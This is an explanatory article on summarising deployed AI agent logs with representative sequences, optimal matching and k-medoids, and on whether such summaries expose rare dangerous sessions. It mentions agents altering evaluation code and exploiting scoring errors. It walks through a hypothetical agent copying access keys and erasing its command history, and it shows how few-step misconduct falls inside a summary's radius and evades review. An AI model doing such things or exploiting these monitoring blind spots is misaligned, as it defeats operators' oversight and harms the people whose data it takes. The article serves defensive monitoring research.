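# Representative sequences as summaries of deployed AI sessions, and whether they can reveal rare dangerous ones

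## What is a representative sequence, and what would it summarise in AI logs?

A representative sequence is a real sequence that an analyst picks from a large collection to stand for the others. Sociologists use such sequences to summarise life histories. For example, one young person's actual path from school through a few months of training into steady work may stand for a couple of hundred people who took roughly the same path. Companies that run AI assistants and agents have similar but far larger collections, because every run leaves a step-by-step record. A few well-chosen records could show an operator what the system ordinarily does, but it is much less clear that they would show the few occasions when it did something dangerous.

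AI companies handle too much traffic for people to read it all. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* puts the company's traffic at 2.5 billion prompts a day as of July 2025. At one minute per prompt, a person could read 480 in an eight-hour day, so reading a single day's prompts would take about five million people. Privacy is another obstacle. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic monitors its models for misuse, and they consider human reading of traffic that no filter has flagged both impractical and a potential privacy problem. Even for research teams with far smaller collections, *Seven simple steps for log analysis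 in AI systems* (2026) calls reading every transcript of a large dataset impractical and suggests sampling some for closer review. Models can do much of the reading, but a person eventually has to review something short. The number of sessions that people or models can examine in full is the reading budget, and a set of representative sequences is one way of using it.

### From a session to a state sequence

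A session is one continuous run of an assistant or agent, with a user or on a task. An assistant's session is mostly conversation. An agent also calls tools, such as a file editor or a web search, reads the results, and chooses its next step. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the log of an agent's work on a task contains the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs.

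Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, the documentation of a common file format for such logs, gives a short example. A user asks for the current share price of Alphabet. The agent notes that it needs live data, calls a financial search tool with the ticker symbol, and reports the returned price of $185.35. The session takes three steps and five seconds, and costs less than a tenth of a cent. The file records each message, the arguments of the tool call, the tool's output, the times and the costs.

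Outcome scores leave all of this out. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) bases its argument on this omission, since a benchmark records what the agent achieved and only the log shows how and why. An agent that fixes a program may get the same score as one that tampers with the tests.

The ordered steps of a session make up its trajectory. To compare thousands of trajectories, an analyst first has to strip them down. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the way a program handles dates. The agent opens two files, changes a line, runs the tests and sees one fail. It changes the code again, runs the tests again, and this time they pass. It asks the user whether the old date format still matters, gets an answer, and submits the fix. With five labels, the session becomes:

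read, read, edit, test, edit, test, ask, submit

This is a state sequence, which *Analyzing and Visualizing State Sequences in R with TraMineR* (Gabadinho, Ritschard and colleagues, 2011) defines as an ordered list x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_ℓ) of elements from a finite set A, the alphabet. Here ℓ is 8 and A holds five labels. The definition also requires that the elements be states, which can last, rather than events, which happen at a moment, and that an element's position carry information, such as a date, an age or the distance from the start. Agent logs fit this definition a little awkwardly, because running a test is closer to an event than being unemployed is, and the fourth position in the example means "fourth step", which may have come two seconds or two hours after the third.

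The recoding also discards nearly everything the agent wrote and touched. "Read" covers opening a help page and opening a file of passwords. Worse, the eight labels above would also fit a session in which the second edit deleted the failing test instead of repairing the code. The distance between the two sessions would then be zero, so no method of choosing representatives could tell them apart. Whether a dangerous session can show up at all therefore depends first on which labels are used.

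Researchers have built their alphabets in different ways. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, took 120 trajectories from three coding agents, with 2,822 steps in total, and sorted the actions into eight categories, such as exploring files, generating a fix and running tests. They mapped familiar tools to categories automatically and labelled the rest by hand. About 8.3% of the actions fitted no category, and they left these out of the later analysis. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used a language model to label 947,383 steps in 27,803 trajectories, or about 34 steps each. Their labels came from a scheme of 10 actions and 46 sub-actions that *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) proposed for agents of any sort, and a single step could have up to three labels. *Divergent Paths* (2026) groups the steps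 of each task by similarity instead of fixing labels in advance. It treats each group as a state and puts every step that belongs to no group into one additional outlier state.

Each of these schemes loses information about unusual behaviour. Bouzenia and Pradel drop actions that fit no category, which were mostly technical oddities such as internal state changes and commands that the software could not parse. The outlier state in *Divergent Paths* marks a step as unusual, but unrelated oddities get the same label. Zhao and colleagues were looking for stable traits of models, so before labelling they sensibly removed very short runs, runs with several agents, and every combination of model, task and surrounding software with fewer than ten trajectories left. An analyst looking for rare events would want some of that material back. These collections also come from benchmarks, where the tasks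 are known and few users have bad intentions. Other studies examine deployed systems, such as *Wink* (2026), which analyses the trajectories of coding agents in production, partly because small datasets cannot show how common each kind of misbehaviour is.

### Where the method comes from

The techniques for handling collections of state sequences are about forty years old and owe a good deal to Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at Chicago. Liao, Bolano and colleagues (2022) recount this history in *Sequence analysis*. Abbott objected to the assumption, behind the regression models that dominated quantitative sociology, that the order of events makes no difference to their outcome. For histories and careers this looked plainly wrong. He then came across a preprint of David Sankoff and Joseph Kruskal's book on comparing sequences, which drew on work on DNA, text editing and cryptography. The book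 introduced Abbott to the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm of 1970, which finds the best way to line up two sequences. From 1983 onward he published a series of papers that adapted these ideas to social and historical questions.

In early studies of this kind, the researcher coded each history as a sequence, measured how different every pair of sequences was, and then reduced the data, usually by sorting similar histories into groups. One of the first applications studied the careers of musicians in eighteenth-century Germany, and others covered bank employees, retirement and states' adoption of welfare programmes. The approach spread slowly at first. Liao and colleagues found 10 Google Scholar results for "sequence analysis" together with "life course" from the 1980s, compared with 2,320 from the 2010s.

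Abbott's complaint about order applies fairly easily to agents. An agent that asks permission and then deletes a folder takes the same two steps as one that deletes the folder and then asks, so counting actions cannot distinguish them. The 2011 article on TraMineR, the sociological software, already listed web log analysis among the uses expected outside sociology.

### Why a real session and not an average

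A summary of numbers usually starts with a mean, and people accept an average of 1.8 children per family even though no family has 1.8 children. A similar approach goes wrong with sequences, for example when we take three short coding sessions and write down the most common label at each step.

| Step | Session A | Session B | Session C | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read | read | read | read |
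| 2 | edit | read | read | read |
| 3 | test | edit | test | test |
| 4 | test | test | edit | test |
| 5 | submit | submit | submit | submit |

Every session contains exactly one edit, but the composite shows an agent that reads twice, tests twice and submits without editing anything. The edit is missing because it occurs at a different step in each session and the calculation treats each step independently. In a real session, the steps depend on one another. An agent submits because it has made an edit, and often tests again because a test has failed.

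In *Extracting and Rendering Representative Sequences*, Gabadinho, Ritschard and colleagues (2011) give this dependence as their reason for working only with sequences that occur in the data. They argue that such patterns are hard to model and that a virtual sequence is "hardly workable" as a summary. The classical alternative is the medoid, the observed sequence with the smallest total distance to all the others. Using a real sequence from a log also lets someone open the full session behind the labels, read what the agent wrote, and find out whether the second edit repaired the code or deleted the test.

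Averages remain useful for other purposes. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) compares 126 pairings of a coding framework with a language model, and describes each pairing by 16 features of its runs, such as which actions occur, when they occur and how errors spread. It takes the median of each feature over hundreds of runs, on the ground that the median gives a stable fingerprint that no single trajectory can provide. This is reasonable, because any real session includes accidents that aren't typical. But the same stability makes the median a poor guide to rare events, since it hardly moves if one run in several hundred ends in disaster.

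### Two reasons for summarising

Which real sequences to pick depends on what the summary is for. Sociology adopted the idea of a representative set from biology, and the idea changed in the process.

A protein database holds enormous numbers of near-duplicates. *UniRef clusters* explains that the UniRef databases group proteins whose sequences agree closely (at 100%, 90% or 50% identity) and show one representative for each group, which hides the repetition while keeping "complete coverage of sequence space". A family of a thousand almost identical proteins gets one entry, and so does a protein with no close relatives. This coverage matters because biologists search the database for proteins similar to an unfamiliar one, and the search fails if the relevant family is missing. *Uniclust databases of clustered and deeply annotated protein sequences and alignments* adds that more even coverage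 can make such searches more sensitive.

Gabadinho and colleagues also remove near-duplicates, but they look for a few "typical" sequences that convey the main traits of a group, and they deliberately don't require these to include outliers. Their example follows 712 young people in Northern Ireland through 70 months of school, further education, higher education, training, employment and joblessness. They divide the histories into four groups and look for representatives that lie close to at least a quarter of each group. Three of the groups need one history each, and the fourth, which contains long spells of joblessness, needs three. The resulting summary of six histories is very easy to read. Requiring a close representative for every person would have made it too long to read easily, because the most varied group alone would need about 60% of its histories.

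An operator of an AI system has reason to pursue both aims. For product decisions, a summary of the main traits is enough. For safety, the biologist's standard is the natural one, because a very rare kind of session may matter enormously. But a log as varied as human requests could require a summary of hundreds of thousands of sessions to meet that standard. Analysts of agent runs tend to favour the common case. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), which is about improving agents, includes a worked example in which agents decide whether to grant access to something. The final answers fall into a cluster of 58, a cluster of 37 and three clusters of one, and the three single answers are treated as negligible. This is reasonable for finding out why the agent usually succeeds or fails, but a security reviewer of an access-control system might have looked at those three answers first.

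### What "rare and dangerous" can mean

Seriously concerning sessions, which make up perhaps one in a thousand sessions in a log or fewer, can be rare in different ways, and a summary would handle each very differently.

The danger may come from a single extreme session, such as one person's only attempt to get help with something terrible, or one agent wiping a company's records. Such a session need not look odd as a sequence. Sumers and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of computer use, in which a model operates a computer on a user's behalf, flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives. In an alphabet of searches, clicks and payments, such an attempt could be indistinguishable from buying garden supplies, because the danger lies in the buyer's intent.

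*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* notes that agents have already altered evaluation code and exploited scoring errors that the designers had not foreseen. If one copy of a model finds such a shortcut, other copies can find it too. Forty such sessions among a hundred thousand are only 0.04% of the log, but because they resemble one another, a method that looks for small clusters could find them, though it would miss a single session.

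Some sessions are harmless on their own but harmful together. Sumers and colleagues give the example of clicking a button on a website, which may be routine testing or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, to explain why judging interactions one at a time falls short. Anthropic describes a real case in which a network of automated accounts produced spam to manipulate search results, though no individual conversation broke the company's rules. Anthropic found the network with Clio, a tool for finding patterns across many conversations, and *Clio* (2024) reports that the company banned the network. A summary could include a representative session from that network, and a careful reader would see nothing wrong with it. The signs of the network are the number of near-identical sessions and the accounts they come from, neither of which is a property of any one session.

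Suppose an operator has a million sessions, a few hundred of which are dangerous in one of these ways. The operator can read only fifty, and chooses the fifty that best represent the rest. The question is whether any of those fifty would reveal the dangerous sessions and, if none does, what the operator can conclude.

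## How is the difference between two sessions measured?

Fifty sessions can represent a million only if each of the million resembles at least one of the fifty, so the analyst has to decide what counts as resemblance. Sequence analysts measure how much two state sequences x and y differ by a distance, d(x, y). Studer and Ritschard (2014), in *A comparative review of sequence dissimilarity measures*, set out the conditions a distance must meet. It can't be negative, it is zero only when x and y are identical, and it is the same in both directions. It must also satisfy the triangle inequality, d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y), which means that going from x to y through a third sequence z is never shorter than going directly.

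Many measures meet these conditions, and Studer and Ritschard conclude that none is best for every purpose. Two careers can differ in which states occur, the total time spent in each, when they occur, how long each spell lasts, and their order. Each measure is more sensitive to some of these differences than to others.

### Counting mismatches

The simplest measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Take two coding sessions of six steps each:

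| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session X | read | edit | test | edit | test | submit |
| Session Y | read | read | edit | test | ask | submit |

The two sessions differ at steps 2, 3, 4 and 5, so their Hamming distance is 4 out of a possible 6. That seems too high. The agent in session Y read one more file at the start, which moved its first edit and first test one step later, so steps that the two sessions share no longer line up.

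The Hamming distance compares two sequences position by position. This suits life histories, where losing a job at 20 is a different event from losing one at 60, but a step's number in an agent's log doesn't have the same significance as a person's age. Agents' sessions also vary in length, so the analyst would have to cut or pad them to use the Hamming distance.

### Optimal matching by hand

Optimal matching allows for shifts. The analyst turns one sequence into the other by inserting, deleting, or substituting one step at a time. Each operation has a cost, and the distance between the sequences is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other. Insertion and deletion usually have the same cost, C. In this example, C is 1 and every substitution has a cost of 2.

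Trying every possible set of operations would take far too long, so software uses the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, the one Abbott found in the literature on comparing sequences. It fills in a grid whose entry D(i, j) is the lowest cost of turning the first i steps of X into the first j steps of Y. Each entry follows from its neighbours:

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + C, D(i, j−1) + C, D(i−1, j−1) + s(xᵢ, yⱼ) }

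The three options are to delete a step of X, to insert a step of Y, and to pair the two steps at a cost s, which is zero if they are the same. With X down the side and Y along the top, the grid looks like this:

| | start | read | read | edit | test | ask | submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| edit | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
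| test | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| edit | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| test | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| submit | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The distance is 4, the entry in the bottom right corner of the grid. Working back through the grid gives an alignment with that distance. Both sessions begin with a read. Inserting another read into X adds 1, after which the edit and the test match. Deleting X's second edit adds 1, replacing its second test with a question to the user adds 2, and the submissions match. If the four Hamming mismatches had each been counted as 2, the total would have been 8.

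Replacing the second edit with the question and deleting the second test also gives a distance of 4, but then the agent appears to have asked instead of editing, rather than instead of testing. Such ties are common. In *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention*, Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar (2026) compared two standard ways of selecting a minimum-distance alignment on 1,586 pairs of differing trajectories from coding and database agents. For 55.9% of the pairs, the two methods disagreed about where in the session the difference lay. A summary can therefore rely on the distance between two sessions, but a reviewer should be wary of software that points to "the step where they diverged".

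Sociologists and researchers who study patients' paths through care mostly use this distance. *Consistency of Optimal Matching-based Clustering for Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2026) cites a review that found that the dominant approach for data of this kind is optimal matching combined with one of two standard ways of grouping sequences. Evaluators of agents use similar distances. *CostBench* (2025), a test of how well agents plan, counts the edits needed to turn an agent's path into the reference path.

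Measuring these differences takes a lot of computation because every session has to be compared with every other. Ten thousand sessions make about 50 million pairs, and if each session has 70 steps, every pair needs a grid of 4,900 entries. A million sessions make about 500 billion pairs. An operator with a very large log would have to work on a sample, which could miss the rare sessions.

### What should an edit cost?

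The costs determine which sessions count as similar, and critics of optimal matching in sociology have complained for decades that these costs are arbitrary. One approach is to set them by hand. For example, an analyst who sees testing and asking the user as two ways of checking the work might lower the cost of swapping them from 2 to 1. The distance between X and Y then falls from 4 to 3.

To make such choices less arbitrary, Studer and Ritschard recommend describing each state by a few attributes and calculating the distance between two states from those. In their example, the attributes are a job's level of responsibility and whether the person is unemployed, so a senior manager is 0.25 from a manager and 1 from an unemployed person. For agents, useful attributes might include whether a step changes anything, whether someone can undo it, and whether it sends data elsewhere.

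Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, set costs by the meaning of tools. They were building harder tests for customer service agents and wanted to pick 50 or 114 varied sequences of tool calls from a pool of 2,000. With plain edit distance, sequences that served quite different purposes ended up in the same group. They therefore made it cheap to swap similar tools:

| Swap | Cost |
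|---|---|
| Same type and same family, such as two flight searches | 0.33 |
| Same type but different families | 0.66 |
| A tool that reads for one that writes | 1 |
| Inserting or deleting any tool | 1 |

A tool's family is the first word of its name. The groups became more coherent, judging by the examples that Keren and colleagues inspected. This worked for their purpose, but a security team would want different weights. Cancelling a customer's booking and updating it are both writes, so swapping them counts as a difference of 0.66, less than swapping a harmless lookup for a harmless update. Swapping two calls to the same tool counts as no difference, even if one looks up the customer and the other a stranger.

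The analyst can also let the data set the costs. Gabadinho and colleagues describe a rule based on transition rates, in which substituting states i and j costs

2 − p(i | j) − p(j | i)

where p(i | j) is the probability that state i comes next when the current state is j. States that often follow each other are cheap to swap. The young people in the Northern Irish study stayed in one state for months on end, so their costs ran only from 1.957, for employment and joblessness, to 1.999, for higher education and training. That is hardly different from charging 2 for everything. Agents switch between activities much more often. If 60% of edits lead straight to a test and 30% of tests lead straight to an edit, swapping the two costs 2 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.1.

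Studer and Ritschard call this rule questionable, and for agents it could treat a risky action as similar to a harmless one. Suppose an agent seldom deletes a folder, but nine times out of ten it reads the list of remaining files immediately after doing so. Then p(read | delete) is 0.9, while p(delete | read) is close to zero because reads are so common. The substitution cost between a deletion and a read is therefore about 1.1, so the rule treats the two as rather similar because the agent usually checks the result of a deletion.

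### How recent work turns agent logs into labels

No choice of costs can distinguish two steps with the same label. Recent studies label steps in several ways, which affect unusual steps differently.

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* uses fixed rules to assign each action to one of six categories: exploration, modification, testing, navigation, utility and unknown. The rules cover 184 patterns of action, of which 97 are forms of tool call and 87 are shell commands. Across 64,380 runs by coding agents, the median share of unknown actions was 0.4%, and the labels agreed closely with human labels for a sample of 500 steps. But accurate rules can still be too coarse for safety work. The utility category, for example, includes both installing a package and submitting the finished work. For part of its analysis, the study expands the set to 36 labels by adding whether the previous step produced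 an error and whether the step falls in the first, middle or last third of the run. These labels separate reading files after an error from reading them at the outset, but they don't record which files were read.

*Divergent Paths* groups similar steps into states using a clustering algorithm and an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. To test how much information the state labels preserve, the study trained a simple classifier on about 33 runs of a task, each labelled a success or failure, and used it to identify failures among the remaining runs. The score was the probability that the classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across three benchmarks and three models, the label sequences scored between 0.68 and 0.95, with the highest scores on customer service and function-calling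 tasks and the lowest on medical diagnosis.

A short list of labels can retain much of what separates success from failure. This is weaker evidence about rare dangers than it may seem, because the study kept only tasks on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and the classifier had examples of both outcomes to learn from. The algorithm also required at least five similar steps to form a state, so an act that an agent performed fewer than five times could not get its own label.

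Both studies used benchmark runs. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, describes a system meant for production logs with millions of steps. It combines several methods to turn the logs into state sequences. Matching text patterns costs almost nothing but labels only the steps that match. Assigning each step to the nearest cluster of embeddings covers all steps at low cost, but the clusters reflect similar wording and may have little to do with what the analyst cares about. A small decision model can apply written definitions to every step at moderate cost, and a full language model can do the same at high cost. Dar marks the decision-model method as experimental. All four methods take time in proportion to the number of steps, so labelling scales much better than comparing all pairs of sessions. Dar also warns that an old set of categories can distort new data when agents' behaviour changes. This could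 happen when a new kind of dangerous act appears.

### Embedding a summary of the whole session

Sessions can also be compared by short summaries instead of by labels for individual steps. A language model writes a sentence or two about each session, an embedding model turns that text into numbers, and the distance between two sessions is the distance between their embedded summaries. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *TraceDance* to find out what people use agents for. They had a model write short phrases for 10,000 sessions from each of two products, the coding agent Claude Code and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw, and sorted the embedded phrases into 20 clusters.

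Unlike a state sequence, the summary can describe content, such as what a user is buying. It also makes sessions of very different lengths easy to compare.

Comparing embeddings of summaries can miss a dangerous step, because a summary mainly describes what the session was about. If an agent spends 69 steps repairing a date function and one step copying a password, the summary could fairly be "fixed a bug in date handling". The copying would then have no effect on the distance, unless the summariser had instructions to mention such things. It is also difficult to trace the distance between two embeddings back to particular steps, whereas optimal matching allows this except when several alignments tie.

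*Divergent Paths* tested a related method without a summariser, which averages the embeddings of all the steps into one list of numbers and ignores their order. The better of two classifiers using these averages predicted failure better than the state sequences in five of nine combinations of benchmark and model and worse in the other four, so neither representation is clearly superior for ordinary failures. However, averaging dilutes each step, so if one step in 70 changes, the average moves by only a seventieth of that change.

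### One dangerous step in seventy

Optimal matching has the same problem with length, and here the arithmetic is exact. To judge whether a distance is large, analysts compare it with the largest distance possible between sequences of lengths l₁ and l₂. Gabadinho and colleagues give it as

Dmax = min(l₁, l₂) · min(2C, S) + |l₁ − l₂| · C

where S is the largest substitution cost. In the worst case, the analyst has to replace every step of the shorter sequence, either by a substitution at S or by a deletion and an insertion at 2C, and then insert the steps that are still missing. For sessions X and Y the maximum is 6 × 2 = 12, so their distance of 4 is a third of it. For two sessions of 70 steps it is 140.

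The last term of the formula can have a large effect on the distances between agents' logs. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, the median length of a run ranged from 10 turns for the most compact type of agent to 44 for the most exploratory. A 10-step session and a 44-step session are at least 34 apart, out of a possible 54, even if the longer one contains every step of the shorter one in the same order. *CostBench* corrects for length by dividing the distance by the length of the longer sequence. That makes short and long sessions comparable, but a single step still counts for little in a long session.

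If a 70-step session differs from a representative in only one step, the distance between them is at most 2 out of 140, or 1.4% of the maximum. By default, TraMineR sets the neighbourhood radius at 10% of the maximum, here 14, and a sequence counts as represented if its distance is less than that. A session with six changed steps is still represented, because its distance is at most 12. It can reach 14 and drop out only if at least seven steps change.

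An agent can do a lot of harm in six steps. It could list a folder of access keys, open one, copy it, upload it to an outside server, delete the upload command from the history and check that it is gone. If the other 64 steps are an ordinary bug fix, the whole session counts as one in the summary.

In general, at a substitution cost of 2 and a radius of 10%, the number of steps that can change unnoticed is just under a tenth of the session:

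| Steps in session | Dmax | Radius (10%) | One changed step, share of Dmax | Steps that can change within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 6 | 3.3% | 2 |
| 70 | 140 | 14 | 1.4% | 6 |
| 300 | 600 | 60 | 0.3% | 29 |

The method thus works tolerably for short sessions and gets worse as agents take on longer jobs. Real sessions seldom match a representative exactly, so the margin is usually smaller. If a session is at distance 10 from its representative, the triangle inequality guarantees that changing one step leaves it within 12, but changing a second could take it to 14. However, one changed step is often enough to make a session dangerous if that step deletes a database.

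### Making dangerous steps count for more

Dangerous acts need states of their own, such as "delete data" or "open credentials", because otherwise they may not change the distance at all. But separate states aren't enough, since one such step still changes a session's distance from another session by at most 2. Once these acts are labeled, the operator can also find the sessions that contain them by searching the log, without measuring distance.

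The analyst can also raise the cost of the dangerous state, but raising the substitution cost alone has no effect. Studer and Ritschard give an example in which replacing a with c costs 10, but deleting a and inserting c costs 2 in total, so the substitution is never used. The cost of inserting or deleting the dangerous state must rise too. If that cost is 14 and swapping the state for an ordinary step costs 15, a single dangerous step moves a session by 15, outside a radius of 14.

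Even this fails if the software recalculates the radius. Under the new costs, a session made up entirely of dangerous steps would lie 70 × 15 = 1,050 from an ordinary one. The new radius would be ten percent of that, or 105. Six dangerous steps add up to 90, so a session containing six can still fall within the radius, as before. The analyst has to keep the radius at its old value of 14.

Another remedy is to compare short stretches instead of whole sessions. In a window of 10 steps the radius is 2, which one fully changed step is enough to reach. Bouzenia and Pradel used windows of four steps and looked for patterns that were unusually frequent in failed runs, and for patterns that were rare overall. But a 70-step session contains 61 overlapping windows of 10 steps, so 10,000 such sessions produce 610,000 windows. At this scale, an extra test or an unexpected question to the user stands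 out as much as a theft of credentials. To rank the windows by concern, someone has to specify which steps are concerning.

All of these remedies therefore work best when somebody has named the danger beforehand. *TraceDance*, for example, takes a plain-language description of a bad behaviour and writes a program that scans the log for signs of it, such as particular errors, arguments or orders of events. A cheap model then checks the candidates. The system built usable sets of examples for eight of nine behaviours that were not in its catalogue. But Min and colleagues exclude behaviours that would require a person or a model to read every session, because of the cost. To build the catalogue, they had a model look for problems in 20,000 sessions and then selected families of behaviour that recurred, so a problem that occurred only once would not have qualified.

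A danger can be named without predicting the exact incident. The broad description "sends data outside the company" covers many attacks nobody has thought of yet, but not acts whose danger lies in the user's purpose, such as an ordinary-looking purchase of chemicals.

The chi-square distance, which Studer and Ritschard review, compares the share of time that two sequences spend in each state and divides each squared difference by that state's overall share. Rare states therefore count for more. If one state makes up 20% of all steps in a log and another makes up one step in 100,000, the same difference contributes 20,000 times as much in the rare state. Nobody has to know that the rare state is dangerous, but it must have its own label, and a harmless state that is equally rare gets the same weight. The basic version also ignores order, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that asked before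 deleting from one that asked afterwards.

Any remedy needs testing on dangerous sessions as well as ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues studied mappings that line up an agent's outputs under two versions of the same prompt or set of tools, so that superficial differences don't count. In one test, a mapping tuned only on benign examples seemed to work on those examples but erased every harmful response in the set. They recommend checking that a mapping removes superficial differences and preserves known differences that matter. An operator could check an alphabet of labels the same way, by planting a few dozen known dangerous sessions in the log and measuring how far they are from the ordinary ones.

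### An example log

To find out what different summaries can reveal, it helps to have a log in which the answer is known. Imagine 10,000 sessions of 70 steps each. Of these, 9,990 are ordinary and belong to 45 types of task, with 222 sessions in each type. The other 10 are dangerous, which makes them one in a thousand. Insertions and deletions cost 1 and substitutions at most 2, so the maximum distance is 140 and the default radius is 14. The distances are as follows:

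| Pair of sessions | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary sessions of the same type | 10 |
| Two ordinary sessions of different types | 40 |
| A dangerous session and an ordinary one | 120 |
| Two dangerous sessions | 10 |

These numbers satisfy the triangle inequality and make every later result easy to check by hand. Each session lies within the radius of every other session of its type and of no session of another type. Real logs are much messier, with types of unequal size and unclear boundaries.

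A distance of 120 is a very favourable assumption. A changed step adds at most 2, so a dangerous session at that distance differs from every ordinary one in at least 60 of its 70 steps. The access key theft described above is at most 12 from an ordinary bug fix. The example also assumes that the labels reflect the danger and that the dangerous sessions are similar enough to form a small group. If a selection rule misses them under these conditions, it would have much less information to distinguish them in a real log.

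## How are representative sequences chosen?

An analyst can calculate representatives from the distances between every pair of sessions, but different rules can give different representatives for the same log. The simplest rule is to choose the session with the smallest average distance to all the others.

### The medoid

Take five short coding sessions. C and D are the sessions X and Y from the worked example of optimal matching.

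| Session | Steps |
|---|---|
| A | read, edit, test, submit |
| B | read, read, edit, test, submit |
| C | read, edit, test, edit, test, submit |
| D | read, read, edit, test, ask, submit |
| E | read, ask, ask, submit |

If insertions and deletions again cost 1 and substitutions 2, the distances are:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
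| C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 19 |

Session A has the smallest total, so it is the medoid. For a group G, Schubert and Rousseeuw (2020), in *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering*, give the definition

medoid(G) = arg min_{m ∈ G} Σ_{x ∈ G} d(x, m)

which means the member m of G whose distances to all members x add up to the least. Leonard Kaufman and Peter Rousseeuw proposed the word in 1987 to distinguish this object from the geometric median, a point that can lie anywhere in space and need not belong to the data. The definition works with any measure of difference, including one that violates the triangle inequality.

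The medoid depends on how many sessions of each kind the log contains. If the log had two more copies of D, D would become the medoid. Its total distance would stay at 11, because identical sessions are at distance zero, while A's would rise to 13.

### Several medoids at once

A single session can't stand for a log with 45 types of task. In k-medoids clustering the analyst sets a number k and looks for the set M of k sessions that minimises the total distance from every session to its nearest medoid:

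TD(M) = Σ_x min_{m ∈ M} d(x, m)

With five sessions and k = 2, there are only ten possible pairs, so we can check them all. A and E give a total distance of 5, because B is 1 from A, and C and D are each 2 from A. B and E also give 5, and no pair has a lower total.

There are more than 10¹²³ ways to pick 45 medoids from the example log of 10,000 sessions, far too many to check. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method is guaranteed to find the best set for a large log in a reasonable time. Most analysts therefore use an approximate method, Kaufman and Rousseeuw's Partitioning Around Medoids (PAM), which has two phases. The first phase starts with the medoid of the whole log, then repeatedly adds the session that lowers the total distance most, until it has k sessions. The second phase considers every swap of one medoid for one other session, makes the swap that lowers the total most, and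 repeats until no swap lowers it further. Each round considers k(n − k) swaps, or 447,975 for 45 medoids in the example log.

Stopping there doesn't guarantee the best set. Suppose the program starts from C and D, with a total of 7. The six possible exchanges give totals of 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 9. None of these is an improvement, so the program stops, although A and E would give 5. It would have to replace both medoids at once to reach that pair. The building phase avoids this problem here because it chooses A first and then E.

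How much worse can the result be? If the distances satisfy the triangle inequality, the total is at most five times the best possible one, according to de Mathelin, Cecchi and colleagues (2025), in *OneBatchPAM*, who add that in practice the error is often below 2%. A small error in the total can still go with quite different representatives, though. Studer (2013), in *WeightedCluster Library Manual*, ran the method on the 712 Northern Irish histories, with k = 4, and got these medoids:

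| Medoid history | Share of the weighted sample |
|---|---|
| 10 months of school, 12 of further education, 48 of employment | 35% |
| 25 months of school, 45 of higher education | 29% |
| 22 months of training, 48 of employment | 28% |
| 22 months of training, 48 of joblessness | 7% |

Two of the four young people chosen as medoids spent the same 22 months in training, after which one had a job for four years and the other had none. This contrast makes the summary attractive, but the choice of medoids can depend on where the search starts. When Studer started the exchanges from groups that another clustering method had found, two of the four medoids changed and the quality of the grouping improved slightly. If an operator reads four sessions chosen this way from a log, a different starting point might have replaced two of them.

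Studer also warns that clustering always produces groups, whether or not the data contain any. One check is the average silhouette, which compares each sequence's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and the four groups above scored 0.4. By Kaufman and Rousseeuw's rule of thumb, a value of 0.5 or less may mean the structure is artificial.

### Medoids in large logs

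PAM first ran on personal computers with 64 kilobytes of memory. It could handle only about 150 cases, because the distance table grows with the square of the number of cases. Schubert and Rousseeuw have since modified the exchange phase. In tests on real data, it ran 458 times faster for 100 medoids and 1,191 times faster for 200, with results of comparable quality. The remaining obstacle is the distance table, which covers 50 million pairs for 10,000 sessions.

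One way around this is to work on samples. The program CLARA, also by Kaufman and Rousseeuw, draws 40 + 2k cases at random, finds their medoids, assigns all the other cases to the nearest one, and repeats this with new samples. It keeps the medoids with the lowest total distance over the whole collection. For k = 45, each sample would hold 130 sessions, and a session that no sample includes can't become a medoid. De Mathelin and colleagues propose measuring the distance from every session to one random batch. All sessions remain candidates, because the batch is used only to estimate how good each exchange is. They prove that a batch whose size grows with the logarithm of n is enough to find, with high probability, the same medoids as the full calculation.

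Different samples can produce different groups. In *Short R Tutorial*, Studer draws 50 samples of 100 Swiss family histories each. When the program looked for five groups, 16 of the 50 samples led to a similar solution, but when it looked for ten, only one did. Studer kept these numbers small to shorten the computation and recommends using far more samples. Still, an operator who wants fifty representatives should run the selection several times and see which ones recur.

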